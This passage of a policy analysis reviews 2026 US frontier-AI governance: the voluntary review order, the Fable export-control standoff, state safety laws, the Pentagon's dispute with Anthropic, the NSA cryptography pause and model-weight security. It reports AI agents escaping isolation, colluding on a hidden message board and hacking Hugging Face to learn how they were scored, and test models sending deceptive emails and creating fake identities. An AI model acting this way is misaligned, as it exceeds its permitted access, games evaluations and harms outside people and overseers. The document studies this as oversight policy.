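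That version is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The government develops a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

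The designation depends only on a model's cyber capabilities. A model could be excellent at AI research, or badly misaligned, and still fall outside the scheme because its hacking ability was ordinary. This is a serious gap for those worried about an intelligence explosion. IFP proposes filling it with a law requiring companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research.

On August 4, officials and the leading companies agreed on the framework's details, which the administration does not plan to publish. Nolan (2026) reported some of them for Fortune in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models,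 including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most.

Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, so a company could have used a model in its own research for months before the government saw it. During the review, however, the framework would reportedly limit the company's staff's access to the model. If so, the review would restrict internal deployment as well as release, but only for a few weeks after a company had chosen to submit its model.

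### The fight over Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration forced two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cyber work.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* lists a 90-minute White House ultimatum on the same day.

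The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts Sacks's claims that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it revealed minor.

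Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It also reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep the ability from attackers, but Anthropic chose the comparison and had a lot to gain from it.

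Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The government let selected American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

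A developer can cooperate with the government's testers and still not know what the rest of the government will do. Officials tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, pulled the model three days after it. Anthropic says CAISI later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Export law lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public notice. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but Rozenshtein says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

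Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt counts as such a release. A user sees the answer but not the weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. But engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still do not cover finished programs. A company sued over the order on June 23, a week before the government lifted it.

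A narrower order covering only the weights would be easier to defend in court. It would not affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, but it would apply to foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein points out that these employees may include the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government therefore has some power over internal use, but it is a clumsy power, because the government can bar foreigners from a project without learning what the remaining Americans, or their AI agents, are doing.

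### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, Trump turned to self-regulation. On September 29 six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, names the signers as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both supply computing power to leading developers and Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI. ("Super intelligence" here is a matter of official style. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence".)

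The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. The company sets up internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether they meet safety requirements, and stop them from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team runs those controls.
3. An outside auditor checks that the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the team, reads the auditor's reports and makes sure that the company fixes what the auditor finds.

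This is much like how public companies manage their accounts, but financial auditors work to legal standards, and a regulator can punish a company for false figures. The accord has no penalty or enforcer, and it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start".

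Deutscher notes that the signers already followed several of these practices. The auditor and the board committee could still help, because people who do not report to the chief executive would see the results. How much they help depends largely on whether auditors can examine models before release and whether anyone outside the company reads their reports.

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. They have 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how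 the government should handle the technology.

The task force will commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability". Clayton will also help run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated", after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

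The warning system could be the most useful part, because it would give one federal office a view across all the companies. But without a legal duty to report, each company decides what counts as an incident, and companies with more to hide have more reason to define it narrowly. Ferguson's presence may matter here because the FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it has often gone after companies for breaking their privacy promises. It might be able to treat a broken public promise about AI safety the same way, though the accord doesn't give it that role.

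### What the states require

State laws impose duties that the federal measures do not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and explain how they follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

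SB 53 also requires large developers to send the emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. This is the clearest existing answer to the problem of unreleased models. But the company makes the assessment, writes the summary and can propose a different schedule, and an emergency office is poorly placed to tell whether the summary is right.

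| Measure | In force | Binding? | What large developers have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Yes | Report on training, security of weights and safety tests |
| Executive Order 14409 | Since June 2026 | No | May offer access up to 30 days before release to partners |
| White House accord | Since September 2026 | No | Set up the four layers of control |
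| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes | Publish a framework; report incidents within 15 days; summarize internal risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Yes | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York had opened registration for large developers by November 2026, according to the trade publication The Paypers, and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted when the governor signed the bill in July. An Illinois auditor will do much the same job as the auditor in the accord, but the law will require companies to hire one.

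A $1 million fine is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, so the laws probably work more through embarrassment, lawsuits and the danger of lying to a state official. The laws also may not last. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws, and notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

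### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation and were not supposed to have internet access. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

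The trouble had begun two months earlier, in early May, when agents running an unreleased model struggled with their assigned tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work. Two OpenAI security researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, explained the incident in early August at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, in a session that Nolan summarizes.

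Hugging Face could have noticed an intruder on its own systems, but nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the notes that led to the intrusion. The public got a detailed account about three months after the first notes appeared. Later in August, OpenAI disclosed that the model had bypassed the mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. On September 29, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, people inside the company had the information, and those with the power to act on it did not.

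No federal safety rule required OpenAI to tell anyone about the notes in May. The review framework did not exist until August, and it would not have applied to a model so far from launch. CAISI could examine the model only if OpenAI offered it. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the main computer crime law punishes deliberate intrusion, so it fits a criminal who sends an agent to rob a bank much better than a company whose test agents escape. The Commerce Department might have tried another export control letter, but that would have kept foreigners from using the model without stopping the agents.

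SB 53 was in force, but it is doubtful whether the incident met its definition of a reportable incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could argue that 700 agents hacking another company for clues about their grades did not qualify. A reporting duty that covered near misses, as aviation's does, would suit AI better, because a warning would have been most useful at the time of the notes in May.

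On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and documents, which no federal agency can routinely demand from an AI developer. The suit may make companies more careful, but it came four months after the break-in, and lawsuits of this kind often take years, which is too slow to provide warnings about models in use today.

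### What Britain's institute can see

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on the companies' consent, but it has used its access more openly. It helped the US government test Fable's safeguards before launch. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then publicly reported that the models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models sent deceptive emails, tried to manipulate people who maintain real software, and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

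Nolan reports that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. This let it see behavior that a test of the finished product could have missed, but it also meant a government tester exposed people outside the test to the models. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring. Any American agency that tests unreleased models will need the same protections.

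British officials can learn a good deal about a model that a company agrees to share, but they cannot force a company to share one. An American company that kept its best model in-house could leave the institute out altogether, much as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

### Should Congress make the rules binding?

Congress has had several chances to replace this arrangement. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Trahan later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would give a civilian-led federal body responsibility for frontier AI. In the Senate, supporters of a bill for mandatory federal review of frontier models tried to pass it without a vote, which is possible only if nobody objects, and one senator objected. The bill can still pass, but its supporters would now need time on the Senate floor and, in most cases, 60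 votes to end debate.

OpenAI has also asked for federal legislation. Its June blueprint proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into national law, an approach that Khan (2026), writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes as "reverse federalism". One federal rule would be simpler for OpenAI than several state ones, but it could be weaker than the strictest of them.

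Opponents of binding rules worry about who would use them. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that even the voluntary framework was turning into a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer government-approved models, since the largest companies are best able to get approval. Technical thresholds also become outdated, as the 10²⁶ rule shows. The Fable dispute is another reason to worry about giving officials more power. They withdrew a widely used product over a flaw that may have been trivial, and its developer was already at odds with the Pentagon.

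The reply is that officials did all this without a licensing law. They already have enough power to shut down a model, but no published standard governs its use, they don't have to explain their decisions, and companies have no quick way to appeal. Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set standards and a process if Washington wants to switch models on and off. Amodei had called for something similar days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit, said the unpublished framework "doesn't work" if only the companies know what is in it.

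Another concern is losing time to China. A 30-day review would take up between an eighth and a quarter of the four-to-eight-month American lead. But if the company can keep using the model internally during the review, the delay affects sales and leaves research almost untouched. Locking out the company's own researchers would slow its research much more, especially if the model does a large share of the work. People who care most about the race should therefore object far more to limits on internal use than to a delayed release, though those limits may be what people who fear misalignment want most.

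Requiring AI companies to disclose information about their models is easier to defend than giving the government power to block those models. A company could quickly tell a federal office that it has a new model, how it is using the model and what has gone wrong, and officials would not have to judge whether the model is safe. A licensing office would have to make that judgment, which even the companies often can't make. If it had to approve every frontier model using today's tests, it would sometimes hold back harmless models and might approve an unsafe one that had learned to behave well under observation.

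## How are US military and intelligence agencies involved?

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can influence AI developers without a licensing law. They buy models, warn companies about threats, and press them not to do or publish certain things. All three can happen to the same company at once, so a developer weighing a security request may also be thinking about its next contract.

### The Pentagon as a customer

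The US military began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with various operations in 2024, according to an appeals court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for combat and administration. In July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts with the same ceiling, mainly to build AI agents for military tasks.

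The four contracts are worth at most $200 million each, or $800 million in total. The leading AI company had annualized revenue of about $20 billion in 2025, so the maximum from one contract would have been about 1 percent of a year's sales. A company of that size can afford to lose the Pentagon as a direct customer. It would suffer more if defense contractors also had to stop using its models, or if other customers saw it as a security risk.

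The public knows little about what models do on classified networks. Claude became available on them early, through the defense contractor Palantir and Amazon's cloud service. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, the military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Outsiders cannot check how long officers have to decide or how often they reject a model's suggestion, so they cannot tell how much control humans have in practice.

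### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. US law does not ban autonomous weapons, so a use could be lawful and still violate one of Anthropic's prohibitions.

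Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to describe what happened next. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

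Other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. On February 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement included principles on surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, so the Pentagon was apparently willing to discuss these subjects with a supplier that accepted its general terms.

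Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. In its brief to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) describes one law as covering government purchasing in general and the other as covering military purchasing. The general law dates from 2018.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law at issue | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal court in California | Military purchasing law | Blocks the designation for the time being |
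| April 8 | Appeals court in Washington | 2018 law | Leaves the designation in force during the case |
| August | Federal court in California | Military purchasing law | Finds unconstitutional retaliation |
| September 25 | Appeals court in Washington | 2018 law | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |

Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. When it tried to use its August victory in the appeals court, the government replied that the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its systems.

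### Security risk or punishment?

A developer keeps shaping its model after selling access to it. Anthropic, for example, decides what Claude refuses to do and trains each new version. The security argument is that a supplier that objects to some missions might alter its model, and a commander who relies on the model during an operation needs to know that it will work.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's majority that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the 2018 law, Bot Mutiny reports. He also wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, so Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

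The free-speech argument is about Hegseth's motive. The government can choose its suppliers, but the First Amendment forbids it to punish a company for its opinions. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can decline to buy a model it dislikes without attaching a damaging label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

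The California court found that the Pentagon's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. A few days before the dispute came to a head, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act on Anthropic, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. Immediately after the government acted against Anthropic, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and told the company that the two sides were "very close". By the August ruling, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas.

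These facts make the free-speech argument stronger than the security argument. OpenAI, Google and every other company that sells a closed model can change it. Anthropic differed from them mainly in openly refusing the Pentagon's terms. The majority's best answer is that judges are poorly placed to decide how much a military can depend on a reluctant supplier. That answer would be more convincing if the department had acted as though it believed the danger was real.

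The ruling matters to other companies because the majority applied the 2018 law, which covers sabotage and other manipulation of a product, to a supplier with no evident wish to harm the United States. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects to this wider meaning of supply chain risk in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it leaves contractors uncertain. A developer that wants to limit how the military uses its models now risks exclusion as well as the loss of a contract.

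On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the September ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

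### Warnings about threats

Intelligence agencies watch foreign hackers more closely than any AI company can. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced computer systems might be close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the partnership said, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. It also told company boards to make sure their defenses would work in a real incident and to use AI to strengthen them.

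The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI itself. The incident seemed to justify the Five Eyes' warning about how capable the technology was becoming, but the agencies had been worried about malicious users and had said less about developers losing control of it.

Companies also warn the agencies about what their unreleased models can do, since a developer is usually the first to know. In 2026, some of the most sensitive discoveries were in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret.

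### The request to pause cryptography research

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption in use, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

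The *New York Times* reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, with any further work going to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The request came weeks before the report, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reported a request to pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

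The NSA has not clearly confirmed or denied asking companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency pushed back on the reports on December 8 and said it was not slowing AI. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published the same day, notes that the agency did not say whether it had made the request. The NSA could have made the request without slowing AI overall, since a pause in one branch of mathematics would leave most AI development untouched. The request probably happened, because two news organizations reported it and the NSA has not directly denied it, but its exact terms are not publicly known.

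On December 2, the government alarmed the public with two notices. The NSA called the companies' discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a separate statement with two other federal bodies, it found no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The notices did not make clear that a threat can be serious without being immediate. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and that even security experts struggled to judge the danger.

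Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

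The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and exact timelines, and tightened security around their most capable models, but the statement did not announce a pause. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than intended.

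### Would a pause help?

The joint statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes between being cautious about publishing discoveries and slowing the research that produces them. It argues that developers should tell the government and the affected parties about a dangerous weakness and give them time to respond before publishing. But people trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less research would leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. The paper also argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

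Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cite her want to continue their research, but the argument about containment can be checked against the gap between American and Chinese models. If China's best public models are four to eight months behind, Chinese researchers might make a similar discovery on their own within about that time, or somewhat later if the discovery required a model as good as the American companies' private ones. A pause in the United States would not delay their work and would only remove the chance that they get the result sooner by stealing it.

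A pause can therefore provide a few more months, but it also means learning less about which systems need replacing first. The extra months have some value because Anthropic and OpenAI need until the first half of 2027 to replace their own old encryption, and many organizations will need longer. The case for a pause is strongest when theft is likely and defenders already know what to replace. It is weak if the pause has no end date, because Chinese models will keep improving. The companies say they are restricting access to dangerous results while continuing the research. This approach keeps more of the research's benefit, but it still depends on the companies' ability to guard what they find.

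### Expertise and secrecy

The NSA makes and breaks codes for the US government. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities and handle an encryption crisis. Its employees have security clearances, so they can compare a company's discovery with classified information about what foreign governments can do. In the cryptography case, the companies' disclosures led to a public warning sooner than the companies expected. Eight large technology companies backed the warning. A small civilian office like CAISI would have struggled to do this alone.

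The NSA also spies on foreign communications, and unrepaired flaws can help it do so. This gives it some reason to keep quiet about flaws that American companies need to fix. No public evidence suggests that it kept quiet here, and its quick warning is evidence that it didn't, but outsiders cannot know what the agency leaves out.

VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June is much stricter in practice than on paper, and its secrecy would make mistakes harder to correct. The account is hard to check because it names none of the models, and VandeHei approves of the arrangement.

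Anthropic could sue over the supply chain designation because it was a formal decision by Hegseth. When a company quietly agrees to an NSA request, a judge has nothing to review, and competitors and independent researchers may never hear about it. The public learned of the reported pause through the press. Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies and leads the president's AI task force, could publish the number and duration of such requests without revealing technical details.

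It is also hard to call a request voluntary when the government has shown that refusing can have consequences. In 2026, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use of Claude, and the NSA reportedly wanted a new limit on what Anthropic could study. A company that relies on government contracts has reason to agree to both, whatever its safety staff think.

### How close is this to *AI 2027*?

The Pentagon became a customer earlier than *AI 2027* predicted. In the scenario, it starts contracting directly with the leading company in late 2026, about a year and a half after the first real $200 million contract. The scenario correctly predicted that officials would care most about cyber abilities and that companies would brief the security agencies about unreleased models. Hegseth's proposal to use the Defense Production Act also resembles the plans of the scenario's officials, but they wanted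 to move computing power to the leading company, while he was in a dispute over one company's terms.

The fictional OpenBrain becomes something like a favored defense contractor, which the government protects as the country's best hope of winning. In reality, the Pentagon excluded one leading developer and had an agreement with another within days. It could do this because several companies were close to the frontier. If one company gained a large lead, the military would find it much harder to do without that company, which could then insist on its own limits.

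*AI 2027* also predicted that the courts would be too slow to matter. A California judge blocked one of the designations 23 days after Hegseth's formal determination, but the other remains in force. There is no public sign that military or intelligence officers have joined a company's security team, as they do in the scenario, or that a joint committee votes on how a company uses its models.

The reported NSA request has no close match in the scenario, where the White House mostly wants its leading company to go faster. The fictional committee considers stopping Agent-4, but only after finding evidence of misalignment. The real officials worried about what China could do with stolen research. They would have had much less reason to step in over a misaligned model with no unusual talent for mathematics or hacking.

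## Can AI companies keep their models from foreign spies?

AI companies probably can't protect their models from a powerful state that makes stealing one a top priority. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) concluded that no company could yet protect a model from the best state hackers, and nothing made public since shows that one can. The officials who reportedly asked for a pause in cryptography research had good reason to worry about theft.

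### What a thief gains

Theft of a model's weights can erase a lead within hours, because the weights contain the result of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and those figures exclude most of the investment behind the models.

A thief still needs chips to run the model. With stolen weights, China could run AI researchers as good as the leading developer's, but its compute would limit how many. In March 2025, China had about a fifth as much AI supercomputing power as the United States. If an American project could run 200,000 copies of a model, a Chinese project with a fifth of the compute could run 40,000. The stolen model would also start to go out of date once the developer trained a better one.

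Research ideas are easier to smuggle out than model weights. A model's architecture, the design that engineers choose before training, can leave a company "in the mind of an engineer", as RAND puts it. Weights take up terabytes, so defenders can watch for the transfer or slow it down. One of the fictional models in *AI 2027* is a 10-terabyte file. Copying it in two hours requires a connection of about 1.4 gigabytes a second. If the data center can send out only 1.3 megabytes a second, copying it takes three months. Limits like this don't work on ideas, and a company may never notice that an idea was stolen because it still has the idea itself.

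Ideas may also be worth more to a country short of chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. On that estimate, a developer one year behind could get about three times as much from its training compute by learning the leader's methods, and it would keep that gain for every model it trained afterwards.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a company's model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. It then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should usually stop.

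| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations, of which the top countries can run more than 100 a year | 4 |
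| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | 8 |

The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. The first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, gives builders of AI data centers requirements to work from.

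### Where the companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 assessment, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3, which leaves them open to foreign governments. Lisa Thiergart gave a slightly lower estimate in an undated talk, *Security*. She thought most companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4. Both are outsiders' estimates that cannot be checked, because companies publish too little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a common feature of 12 companies' policies, but these policies describe what the companies intend to do. A former member of Anthropic's security team argued in a talk that *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

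The AI Futures Project gave a harsher assessment in August 2026. It thought Anthropic and OpenAI did not deserve an SL3 rating on RAND's scale because they were not yet secure against AI agents, though it allowed that they might be doing better at protecting weights alone. The break-in at Hugging Face had just provided an example of the threat from such agents. RAND's scale does not make clear where AI agents rank among attackers, but an agent working inside a company already has access that a foreign hacker would have to gain.

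Recent security lapses also make a high rating hard to believe. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorized users reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The month before, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool. Neither lapse gave anyone the model weights, but spies could exploit mistakes like these.

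### Spies and insiders

The best-documented theft involves Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in early 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on August 20 a federal judge upheld the theft conviction but acquitted Ding of economic espionage. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found no proof that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

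Washington still sanctioned the business network, as Hess (2026) reported in October in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*. Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Another case began on September 30, when OpenAI found a recorder hidden in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, on October 9. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the room as a place where executives often discussed unpublished research, strategy and dealings with government. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device in company conference room*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had no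 sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The charge is unproven, and the complaint does not explain what the recordings were for. If it is true, the engineer tried to record executives' private conversations, which securing the model weights would not have prevented.

In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology. Model weights have leaked as well. Those of a Meta language model spread online in March 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024.

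None of these cases shows a foreign government copying the weights of a closed frontier model, but that is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Copying a model through its answers

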